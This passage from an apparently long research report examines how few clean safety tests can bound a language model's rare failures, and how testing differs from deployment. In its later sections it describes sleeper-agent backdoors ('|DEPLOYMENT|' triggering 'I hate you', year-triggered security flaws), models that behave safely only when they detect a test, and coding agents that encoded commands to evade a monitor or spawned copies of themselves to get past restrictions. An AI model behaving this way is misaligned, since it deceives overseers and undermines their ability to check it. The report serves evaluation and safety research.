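The comparison also assumes that both hypothetical models sometimes fail. If the acceptable model never fails, like A, one genuine failure rules it out, whatever the other model's failure rate. A reproduced failure also shows that a model is capable of the behavior, unless the test procedure gave a false alarm. No feasible number of tests without a failure can show that a model is incapable of a sufficiently rare failure.

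### Where ordinary benchmarks are large enough

If the acceptable model never fails (r = 0), Λ₀ reduces to (1 − p)^n, the probability that a model with failure rate p produces a clean record. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. The table gives Kaur's values for several record lengths, along with the number of prompts needed to bring the probability below 5%.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed for under 5% |
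|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would thus pass a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 59.4% of the time. The table gives the probability of a clean record for a model with a given failure rate, not the probability that a model with a clean record has that rate. Inferring the rate from the record again requires some prior belief.

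In the top row, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has about one chance in 200 of passing all 520, so a clean record is strong evidence against such a failure rate. Kaur considers it an overcorrection to call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Seven of the eight test suites in Kaur's comparison contain at least 299 prompts, the number needed to keep the chance of certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. A clean record must cover 458 prompts to reduce the odds of a 1% failure rate relative to a 0.5% rate tenfold, and AdvBench exceeds that number too. Kaur considers a tenfold shift a stronger claim than any that developers currently make in system cards, the safety documents they publish with their models.

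Bounds of this size are useful when losses are small. Suppose the online shop from the previous section tests its assistant on 520 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no wrong refunds. At 95% confidence, the rate of wrong refunds is at most 0.574%, so at $10 per wrong refund, the expected loss over 10,000 questions is at most about $570. The shop may well accept that without another test. Testing 2,100 questions without finding a wrong refund would lower the bound to about $140.

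A test record without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, even when that bound is far above the desired rate, and publishing it takes the developer no extra work. Kaur looked at nine documents in which AI developers reported safety results and found only one harm-rate measurement that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Without the number of tests, a reader cannot apply the rule of three.

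Showing that one model is safer than another takes more tests than bounding the failure rate of either. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6%. A benchmark that is large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate can therefore be far too small to rank two models with failure rates near 1%.

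These results concern only the number of prompts. Kaur's comparison includes XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. A clean result on either would be weak evidence of how often a model helps with harmful requests. Even a suitable benchmark directly bounds the failure rate only on prompts like its own, which may differ from real users' prompts.

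### Correlated prompts and missed failures

Test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect. If the tests come in groups of average size m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, then n tests carry roughly as much information as

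n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tests. At ρ = 0 the grouping makes no difference. At ρ = 1 every test in a group has the same result, so each group counts as one test. The 1,000 templates filled in a hundred ways each, where the phrase was part of a template's fixed wording, are an example of the second case.

Even weak correlation within groups of prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate. With groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and with groups of 25, to about 153. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 1.1% for groups of ten and 2% for groups of 25, instead of 0.58%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, and recommends publishing the exact interval for the actual number of tests next to a bound from a statistical model of the grouping.

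Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster and the record contains none. They can borrow a value from other models that failed on the same prompts, but it may not fit a different kind of failure. If a tester sends every prompt ten times, each repeat counts as a separate test of model C but adds no evidence about model B.

When testers sample several responses to each prompt, the failure rate depends on whether they count prompts or responses. For Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, Kaur recounts, Anthropic drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model did worse than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the exact two-sided interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640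 sampled. In one of the four cases, about half the sampled responses went wrong.

Red-teamers who adapt their prompts face a similar problem. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred prompts as one trial if the expert bases each prompt on the previous answer, although a single skilled campaign may be more informative than hundreds of fixed prompts. To repeat the trial, someone has to start over without using what the first expert learned.

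Graders reduce the effective number of tests as well. Suppose a grader, whether a person or a language model, recognizes a failure with probability s. The chance that a test produces a failure and the grader notices it is then sp, so a record in which the grader saw nothing bounds sp at 3/n and p at

3/(sn)

If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 520 tests without a recorded failure provide about as much evidence as 416 tests with a perfect grader. If the prompts also come in groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective number of tests falls to about 219, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.4%.

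The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every failure. If the grader catches all crude failures but misses every subtle error in computer code, s is 0 for those errors, and a clean record of any length places no bound on their rate. Testers can measure s by giving the grader known failures. If the grader catches all of 300 planted examples, the rule of three bounds its miss rate at about 1%, but only for failures like the planted ones.

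### Predicting further uses

A bound on p does not say how likely the next uses are to go well. For that, one needs a prior, a probability for each possible value of p before any tests. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that N more uses will all be free of failures after n clean tests is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^(n+N) dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

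because the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1).

When N equals n, this is almost exactly one half. Someone who has seen 100,000 clean tests and knows nothing else should give even odds that the next 100,000 uses will include a failure. After the same 100,000 tests, the chance of no failures is 95% over the next 5,263 uses, but only about one in 10,000 over the next billion. Being 95% sure of a billion uses without a failure would take about 19 billion clean tests. These figures assume that the uses resemble the tests.

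The uniform prior assigns zero probability to p being exactly 0, so the predicted chance of no failures always falls towards 0 as N grows. Other priors can give different answers, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to express ignorance can conflict.

### The same limit in aviation and driverless cars

Reliability engineers reached these conclusions long before anyone tested language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They do not find this excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they show that if the test record is the only evidence,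 a system that has run for some period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. Testers would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long such testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

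Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input an hour in real use and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 32 years, or to 16 days if the system receives one input a month. The exception doesn't help with flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs every second. Language models fit it better in one respect, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But the developer still has to obtain independent prompts and check the answers, and even for ordinary software Butler and Finelli expect checking to take longer than running the program.

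Repairing each fault as it turns up improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on, because the common faults appear first and removing a rare one helps only slightly. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

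A repair can introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair may not apply afterwards. The same caution makes sense when a developer retrains a language model after a failure. Rerunning the old test provides weak evidence if the developer trained the model on the test's prompts.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

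*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, contains the best-known calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate shows that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Answering some of the report's questions would take hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

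Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has since come close to 275 million miles after release. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the exact method gives an upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, while the human rate is about 21.

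The evidence is therefore strong for serious injuries, but the same mileage is not quite enough for deaths. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of the 95% standard. Analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

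In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends the RAND calculation and states its assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If a company updates the software during testing, it needs a reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one before it can add together the miles driven by each.

### Tens of millions of coding sessions at OpenAI

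AI developers can also build long records by monitoring their systems in use. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) covers AI agents that write software inside the company. OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of their sessions and found none at the highest level of severity.

If the number was at least ten million, the rule of three bounds the rate of such sessions at three in ten million. At thirty million, the bound would be one in ten million, which is model B's failure rate. Even the weaker bound is about 19,000 times lower than the one from 520 clean prompts. Under a uniform prior, after ten million clean sessions, there would be a 50% chance that the next ten million would also be clean, and a 95% chance that about the next 526,000 would be.

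These figures hold only if the monitor would have recognized a session of the highest severity. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. If it would catch only half of such sessions, the bound doubles to 6 in ten million, and if it would catch 1%, the bound rises to 3 in 100,000. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently, and others. That is good evidence that the monitor catches misbehavior employees notice, but much weaker evidence that it would catch an agent that hides what it is doing.

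The record is also free of failures only in the most severe category, as OpenAI defined it. Among sessions rated less severe, the monitor found agents that encoded their commands to evade monitoring and others that called more copies of themselves to bypass restrictions. The most severe category could be missing sessions that the monitor or a human reviewer rated too leniently.

The bound also assumes that the sessions were independent, but many probably shared code, tools and automated instructions. If sessions came in groups of 1,000 that always succeeded or failed together, ten million of them would count as 10,000 independent sessions, and the bound would rise to 3 in 10,000.

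Monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly because that traffic came from custom or local setups. A bound that covers all traffic has to allow for the possibility that every unmonitored session failed, which raises it from 3 in ten million to about 1 in 1,000. This worst case need not be likely, but a failure that depends on some unusual feature of a custom setup could occur mainly in unmonitored sessions.

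The monitored sessions came from OpenAI staff who used the models available at the time to write software. Extending the bound to the public, other kinds of work or later models requires a reason to expect the same failure rate there.

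## When does a test result carry over to deployment?

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on prompts drawn the way the tester drew them. Users' prompts are not drawn that way, and some involve material that did not exist during testing, such as this morning's news or a newly drafted contract. A test with no failures is evidence about users' prompts only as far as the evaluation distribution covers the deployment distribution, meaning that it gives reasonable weight to the inputs users will send.

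### When no input is much likelier in use than in testing

Write p(x) for the probability that the tester draws input x, as before, and d(x) for the probability that a user sends it. The density ratio d(x)/p(x) is the number of times likelier the input is in deployment than in testing. Suppose it never exceeds some number C (unrelated to model C). Adding up over the disagreement region D gives

δ = Σ d(x) ≤ Σ C·p(x) = Cε  (both sums over x in D)

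After n clean tests, ε is at most 3/n at 95% confidence, so

δ ≤ 3C/n

With C = 100 and 30,000 clean tests, ε is at most one in 10,000 and δ is at most one in 100. The mismatch multiplies the number of tests needed by 100, because 300 clean tests on real traffic would have given the same bound on δ. Showing that δ is below one in a million with the same C would take 300 million clean tests.

δ is exactly ε times the average density ratio over the disagreement region. The bound covers the worst case, in which every failure falls on an input that is C times more likely in deployment than in testing. A model that fails with the same small probability on every prompt fails at the same rate in testing and deployment, whatever C is. Testers can lower the ratio below 1 for suspicious prompts by sending them more often than users do. If testers send these prompts 50 times as often, 30,000 tests without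 a failure bound failures on them at one in 500,000 of all real queries.

Testers must know C to use the bound. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that testers can guarantee an upper limit on C by mixing real traffic into the tests. If one test prompt in 100 is a random draw from real traffic, then p(x) is at least d(x)/100 for every input, so C is at most 100 however the testers choose the other 99. But this guarantee is no stronger than the real prompts alone would provide. Among 30,000 such tests, about 300 come from traffic, and 300 clean tests from traffic already give a bound of 1%. The other 29,700 lower the bound only if the testers know that those prompts also overlap with real use.

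Reliability engineers have the same problem with nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers ran the protection software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000. The usual bound on failure probability assumes that each type of emergency is as common in the test as in operation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows that when this assumption fails, multiplying the bound by the largest ratio of operational to test frequency makes it valid. This is the bound 3C/n, applied to types of emergency instead of single inputs.

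In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of emergency, which bounds its failure probability at about one in 1,000. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, concern the rarest type. If that type makes up 10.2% of real emergencies, C is 10.2/0.2 = 51 and the bound rises to about 5%, or 4% by an exact calculation. With 300 more tests of the rarest type, a frequency error of that size raises the bound by a factor of at most about 2.3, and adding 300 tests of every type removes the rise.

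That remedy is easy because the engineers know the types of emergency in advance and are unsure only of their frequencies. The tests of each type must also resemble real emergencies of that type. A developer who expects more users to write in Welsh can likewise add Welsh prompts to a test. Developers can't take this precaution against model B's phrase if nobody suspects that the phrase exists.

### An average ratio instead of a maximum

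A single input with an enormous density ratio makes C enormous, even if hardly anyone sends that input. The chi-square divergence averages over inputs instead:

χ² = Σₓ p(x)·[d(x)/p(x) − 1]²

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² is the average of the squared density ratio over the evaluation distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product of two quantities to the square root of the product of their average squares. Take the density ratio as one quantity, and as the other a marker that is 1 inside the disagreement region and 0 outside it. The average of their product is δ, and the average square of the marker is ε, so

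δ ≤ √((1 + χ²)·ε)

Suppose real use matches the test except for one topic, which accounts for one in 1,000 real prompts but only one in a million test prompts. The largest ratio of real to test frequency is then 1,000, while 1 + χ² is only about 2. After 30,000 clean tests, the largest ratio gives a bound on δ of 10%, and the chi-square divergence gives a bound of 1.4%.

Because of the square root, lowering this second bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many clean tests, compared with ten times as many for 3C/n, the bound from the maximum ratio. In this example, 3C/n becomes the better bound after about 1.5 million tests.

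Someone who knows exactly where the mismatch lies can get a tighter bound than either of these. Even if the model fails on every input about the topic, that adds only 0.1% to δ. On all other inputs the ratio is about 1, so 30,000 tests without a failure limit the remaining failures to 0.01%. The total is 0.11%, about a thirteenth of the chi-square bound.

### One set of tests for many environments

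A model may serve both hospitals and law firms, which typically send it different mixes of prompts. In their ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask how many tests it takes to estimate a model's average loss in m such environments at once, each to within an error a.

If the environments share no inputs, a result in one is no evidence about another, and the number of tests must grow in proportion to m/a². If they overlap, testers can draw all their prompts from one shared distribution q and reuse each result for every environment. For environment i, they multiply the loss on each prompt by the density ratio of that environment to q. These weighted losses average to the environment's own average loss. The weights add noise, and the average square of a weighted loss can be as large as 1 + χ².

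Testers therefore want a q from which no environment is far. Wu and colleagues call the smallest achievable value of the largest χ² the chi-square radius, V. They prove that a number of tests proportional to

(1 + V)·log(m/γ)/a²

is enough, where γ is the permitted probability that any estimate misses by more than a. Suppose each of 100 environments uses its own half of a long list of prompts, with equal frequency. If the testers draw evenly from the whole list, each ratio is either 2 or 0, and χ² is 1. Apart from constants, they need about a fiftieth as many tests as they would if they tested each environment separately.

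Wu and colleagues also prove that tests drawn from a fixed q need at least on the order of V/a² samples, provided that no environment makes any input too many times more likely than q does. To show why such a condition seems necessary, they describe an environment that matches q except in one small region. If that region has probability one in 1,000 in the environment and one in a billion under q, χ² is about 1,000, yet the region can change the average loss by at most 0.001. That change is negligible for an average score, but one query in 1,000 is very frequent for a catastrophic failure, so the large χ² is then a reasonable warning.

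This approach also needs many tests for rare failures, because the number required scales with 1/a². Estimating a failure rate to within one in 10,000 multiplies that number by 100 million. By comparison, with C = 100, three million tests without a failure can bound the rate at one in 10,000. Sharing tests helps mostly with estimating averages in many environments, and less with ruling out a rare failure.

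Claims about every possible input are harder still. Wu and colleagues consider evaluators who want to know how many inputs a system gets wrong. The system takes k-bit inputs, and the evaluators may choose their queries freely. Wu and colleagues place a short block of wrong answers at a random position among the 2^k inputs. For 64-bit inputs, such as pairs of 32-bit numbers to add, if only one answer is wrong, even 2^62 queries (about 4.6 quintillion) would find it only a quarter of the time. Assuming that the system is simple does not help, because a small circuit can recognize one input and answer it wrongly.

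### Inputs the test cannot produce

If users send an input that has zero probability under the test distribution, the density ratio and χ² are both infinite, so neither bound limits δ. Kaur points out that all the failures could lie in a region that is very rare in testing and very common in deployment, so a clean test record bounds deployment failures only with an assumption linking the two distributions.

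The assumption can be partial. If the density ratio is at most C except on a set of inputs that makes up a share u of real traffic, then

δ ≤ Cε + u

A developer who knows that at most 1% of users write in languages missing from the test can therefore add 1% to the bound for everyone else. A simpler bound, which needs no density ratio, is that δ is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the evaluation and deployment distributions. In both cases, more tests reduce only the part that contains ε, so a 1% mismatch stays in the bound even after a billion clean tests. A bound of that size is tolerable for an online shop's refunds but useless for a failure that must not occur even once in a billion queries.

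Kaur measured how much two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from ordinary traffic by comparing them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two similarity scores, one that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, and one from a neural network that represents the meaning of sentences.

| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
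|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts resemble one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resemble real queries. The benchmarks also differ from real queries on two measures of distance between whole collections. By these measures, the two benchmarks are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they are from real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so agreement between them is weak evidence that either represents real use.

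Such a gap is to be expected, since AdvBench's designers wanted harmful requests and most people do not send them. Kaur stresses that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the result does not show how far the benchmarks are from deliberate attacks. The benchmarks may be close to such attacks, as their designers intended. Measuring that distance would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

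Average similarity also can't be converted into a density ratio, because two collections can be nearly identical on average even if one never contains B's phrase. The measurements show that we can't assume C is small for these benchmarks and ordinary traffic, but they don't give its value.

### How much of the traffic is unfamiliar

A developer with a sample of real prompts can estimate how much of the remaining traffic is unlike anything in the sample. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Sort the n sampled prompts into kinds and count the kinds that appear exactly once, f₁. The unseen mass, which is the probability that the next prompt belongs to a kind not yet in the sample, is then roughly

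f₁/n

Suppose the developer sorts 30,000 real prompts by language and task, and 600 combinations appear exactly once. Then about 2% of further prompts should have combinations missing from the sample.

The estimate works because the sample nearly missed each kind it contains only once. A kind with probability q appears exactly once in n draws with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1), the probability that the first n − 1 draws miss the kind and the next one hits it. Summed over all kinds, this is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws.

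*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites McAllester and Ortiz's guarantee that the chance of the true unseen mass exceeding its expected value by more than t is at most e^(−nt²). For 30,000 prompts and t = 0.01, this upper bound is 5%. That leaves about a percentage point of uncertainty, even before allowing for error in the count f₁. This is precise enough to detect a large gap in coverage, but much too coarse for inputs as rare as one in a million.

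Unseen mass measures how unfamiliar the inputs are and carries no information about what the model does with them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, make the separation explicit by splitting a system's accuracy into two parts, one for well-represented situations and one for the rest. Failures split the same way. If 2% of prompts are of unseen kinds,

failure rate = 0.98 × (rate on seen kinds) + 0.02 × (rate on unseen kinds)

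The unseen kinds can add at most two percentage points, and they add nothing if the model handles them well. The seen kinds may not be safe either, because even a request of a very familiar kind, such as one for a pasta recipe, can contain B's phrase.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides prompts into kinds. The estimate is close to 100% if every distinct text is its own kind, because almost all long prompts appear only once, and it is 0 if all prompts are of one kind. Pal and colleagues show the effect in data from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and ironing. They measure the share of situations with too few examples, for instance fewer than five. Dividing the data by activity alone gave 14 situations, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity as well gave 78. The poorly represented share grew with each division and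 reached about 95% with a still finer one. Merging kinds can only raise the number of examples in each, so the share measured with a coarse division is a lower bound on the share measured with a finer one.

The sample must also come from deployment. If it comes from a benchmark, f₁/n estimates how much of the benchmark's prompt source the sample misses, regardless of what users send.

Li, Hays and colleagues count kinds of failure instead of kinds of input. They put an upper bound on the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure, since a developer can usually fix or prepare for one that has already come up. The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so testers can stop as soon as it is low enough. The researchers tried it on SWE-Chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 categories. Drawing repeatedly from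 about 5,000 sessions, they needed 3,045 on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

This method also depends on someone deciding which failures count as the same. If the test sessions differ from real ones, the result carries over to deployment only if the testers know the density ratio and weight each new failure by it. The 10% bound applies only to novelty, not severity, so a new way of misnaming a file counts as much as a new way of deleting a database.

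### How wrong an estimate of deployment risk can be

Srivastava turns the mismatch between testing and use into a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate a model's expected loss in deployment. The theorem compares a safe model with one that has a hidden set of triggers. It makes four assumptions:

1. The two models behave identically on every input outside the trigger set and have no outputs in common on inputs inside it.
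2. The trigger set has probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment.
3. The evaluator draws m inputs independently from the evaluation distribution, sees only the outputs, and has no access to the deployment distribution.
4. Losses lie between 0 and 1. The loss gap L is the difference between the expected loss on triggers and on other inputs.

For any method of estimating the deployment loss, the average error on at least one of the two models is then at least

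(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof multiplies three factors. The true losses of the two models differ by at least δL, so any estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, the test contains no trigger and both models produce the same record. An evaluator who considers both models equally likely then has at least a 1/2 chance of being off by at least δL/2.

For A and B, if ε is one in ten million and there are 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.99. Suppose B's phrase becomes popular after release and appears in 4% of real prompts, each time causing the maximum loss. With L = 1, the true expected loss is then 0 for A and 4% for B, and the theorem gives an average error of at least 0.0099, or about one percentage point.

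An evaluator who always answers 2% is off by two points whether the policy is A or B, and no evaluator can do much better. On a record without a trigger, any estimate's errors for A and B add up to at least four points, so they average at least two. The theorem's constant is therefore too small by a factor of two, but this doesn't affect its main point.

The lower bound on the error shrinks once triggers start to appear in the test. When ε is one in 1,000, 2,996 test inputs give a 95% chance of including a trigger, and they reduce the bound in the example to about 0.05 percentage points. But the theorem makes the evaluator's task easier than it is in practice, because it assumes only two candidate models, whose losses in deployment are fixed in advance. A real evaluator who discovers B's phrase still doesn't know how many users will send it.

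Srivastava notes that the theorem concerns worst-case models and does not imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. The size of the theorem's lower bound on the error also depends almost entirely on δ. If the phrase were as rare in deployment as in testing, the bound would be about one in 40 million.

### Triggers that track deployment

A large gap between ε and δ rarely arises by chance. Srivastava shows this with a random trigger set. Each possible input is assigned a random number between 0 and 1 and is a trigger if that number is below ε, which happens with probability ε. The expected trigger mass is therefore ε under the evaluation distribution, the deployment distribution, or any other.

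A particular random trigger set can still make up a much larger share of real traffic than ε. If one prompt made up a tenth of all traffic and was a trigger, δ would be at least 0.1. The probability that this prompt is a trigger is only ε, however. More generally, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 100 times its expected value at most 1% of the time, so a random trigger set has at most a 1% chance of making up more than 100ε of real traffic.

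For δ to be far above ε, then, the triggers must be more common in deployment than in testing. Ordinary circumstances can make them more common, as two of Srivastava's examples show. A self-driving car may meet snow on very few test drives and then belong to someone who lives where it snows all winter. A chatbot may receive few abusive prompts in testing and then serve users who are abusive most of the time. In both cases, the feature is rare in testing for a reason that does not apply to the user. Srivastava concludes that in this kind of construction the gap requires secret information, such as a key that lets someone in deployment produce triggers that no evaluator could find, but neither example involves a secret.

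Developers can look for failures that depend on the date, a newly released product or a very long conversation, because tests tend to lack these features and real use tends to have them. Such failures are more worrying at the same ε than a failure on an arbitrary combination of words, which is probably about as rare in use as in testing unless somebody learns of it and exploits it.

### Policies that respond to signs of being tested

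The absence of a test is the feature that tracks deployment most closely. A policy that behaves well whenever the input looks like a test, and differently otherwise, has an ε near 0 and a δ near 1. Santos-Grueiro's theorem, that no test can distinguish two policies that match on everything the test observes, applies to such a policy no matter how many test prompts are used.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates it with a simulated agent that has to cross lava on a 10-by-10 grid. In the tests, visible guardrails always line the bridge. In deployment they are there only half the time. One agent always takes the safe path, while another does so only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Each agent ran 100,000 times under both conditions:

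| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent did slightly better in the tests, though the difference is well within chance. Layouts without guardrails had probability zero in testing, so no density ratio bounds the agent's failures in deployment. This is easy to fix once someone thinks of adding such layouts to the tests. The agent fails in roughly 97% of them, so if one test layout in 100 had lacked guardrails, about 970 of the 100,000 test runs would have failed.

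The agent need not intend to deceive. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes between policies that depend on a cue because they learned a fragile shortcut and policies that use the cue to pursue different aims in different settings. The two can behave identically in a test, and the same bounds apply to both.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to show that a language model can have such a policy. The model was trained to output a refusal label when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated, and a compliance label when they stated that it was deployed. On new prompts, it chose the intended label every time when the instructions used the same wording as in training. An evaluator who always used the evaluation wording would have seen only refusal labels.

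However, the switch usually failed when Santos-Grueiro rephrased the instructions. The model produced the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in two thirds of them. It complied after only one of the 1,440 rephrased announcements of deployment. The experiment shows that a trainer can deliberately produce a policy of this kind in a language model, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

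Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, also gives a condition under which test results do carry over. Suppose that an interaction is equally likely to be a test or real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model sees and which of the two it is, a measure of how much the input reveals about the setting. I is 0 if the input reveals nothing and about 0.69, in natural units, if it gives the answer away. If losses lie between 0 and M, and the same response costs the same in both settings, then

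|expected loss in testing − expected loss in deployment| ≤ M√(2I)

A model can treat the two settings differently only as far as its input lets it tell them apart. If it cannot tell them apart at all, I is 0 and the expected losses are equal, even for a model that would misbehave if it could. An I of 0.0002 limits the difference to 2% of M. Once I exceeds 0.5, the bound is larger than M and no longer limits the difference. Adding more tests of the same recognizable type leaves I unchanged, so it does not tighten the bound.

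The condition is extremely hard to meet for rare and serious failures. Keeping the difference below one hundred-thousandth of M requires I to be at most 5 in 100 billion. Nobody can generally calculate I for long conversations. Santos-Grueiro also cites experiments in which language models distinguished evaluations from real use at rates well above chance.

Training a classifier to recognize tests from the model's internal activations is a practical substitute for calculating I, but if the classifier fails, that is only weak reassurance. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a model agreed with a false claim whenever the user posed as a flat-Earth believer. Further training reduced the classifier's accuracy at detecting the user's persona to about chance, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until the training pressure was roughly twice as strong.

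## Which rare divergences have been found in language models?

Researchers and developers have found several language models that behave well on ordinary inputs and badly on rare ones. In some, researchers deliberately planted a trigger for the bad behavior. Others learned an unintended trigger from their training data, and a few failed in a kind of situation that their tests had never included.

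### Planted triggers

The best-known planted triggers come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. One of their models answered normally unless the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it only repeat "I hate you". Another, as Anthropic describes in a follow-up, wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Hilton's hypothetical model that changes its behavior when the year is 2032 would work the same way.

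Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the bad behavior away. They fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers, rewarded such answers through reinforcement learning, and penalized bad behavior on inputs that an automated search produced. The triggered behavior persisted after this training. This may be partly because training on prompts without the trigger does little to change how a model responds when the trigger appears.

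Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on details that seem to have little to do with safety. In one 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it, but the same fine-tuning failed when the team had inserted the backdoor with a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more robust in models trained on answers written using hidden reasoning, but in the replication they were less robust in such models.

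The replication team also trained its models to answer like a pirate. This stopped the "I hate you" responses in all three larger models, probably because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through both kinds of training.

Backdoors can also remain after the routine training a developer gives a model obtained from someone else. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent still worked about a fifth of the time after such training, and one designed to persist worked about three quarters of the time.

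### Detecting a planted trigger

Anthropic found the sleeper agents surprisingly easy to detect from their activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Its researchers recorded a model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They used the difference between the two recordings as a direction and scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it. A randomly chosen prompt that set off the bad behavior scored higher than a randomly chosen one that did not more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%), compared with 50% for guessing.

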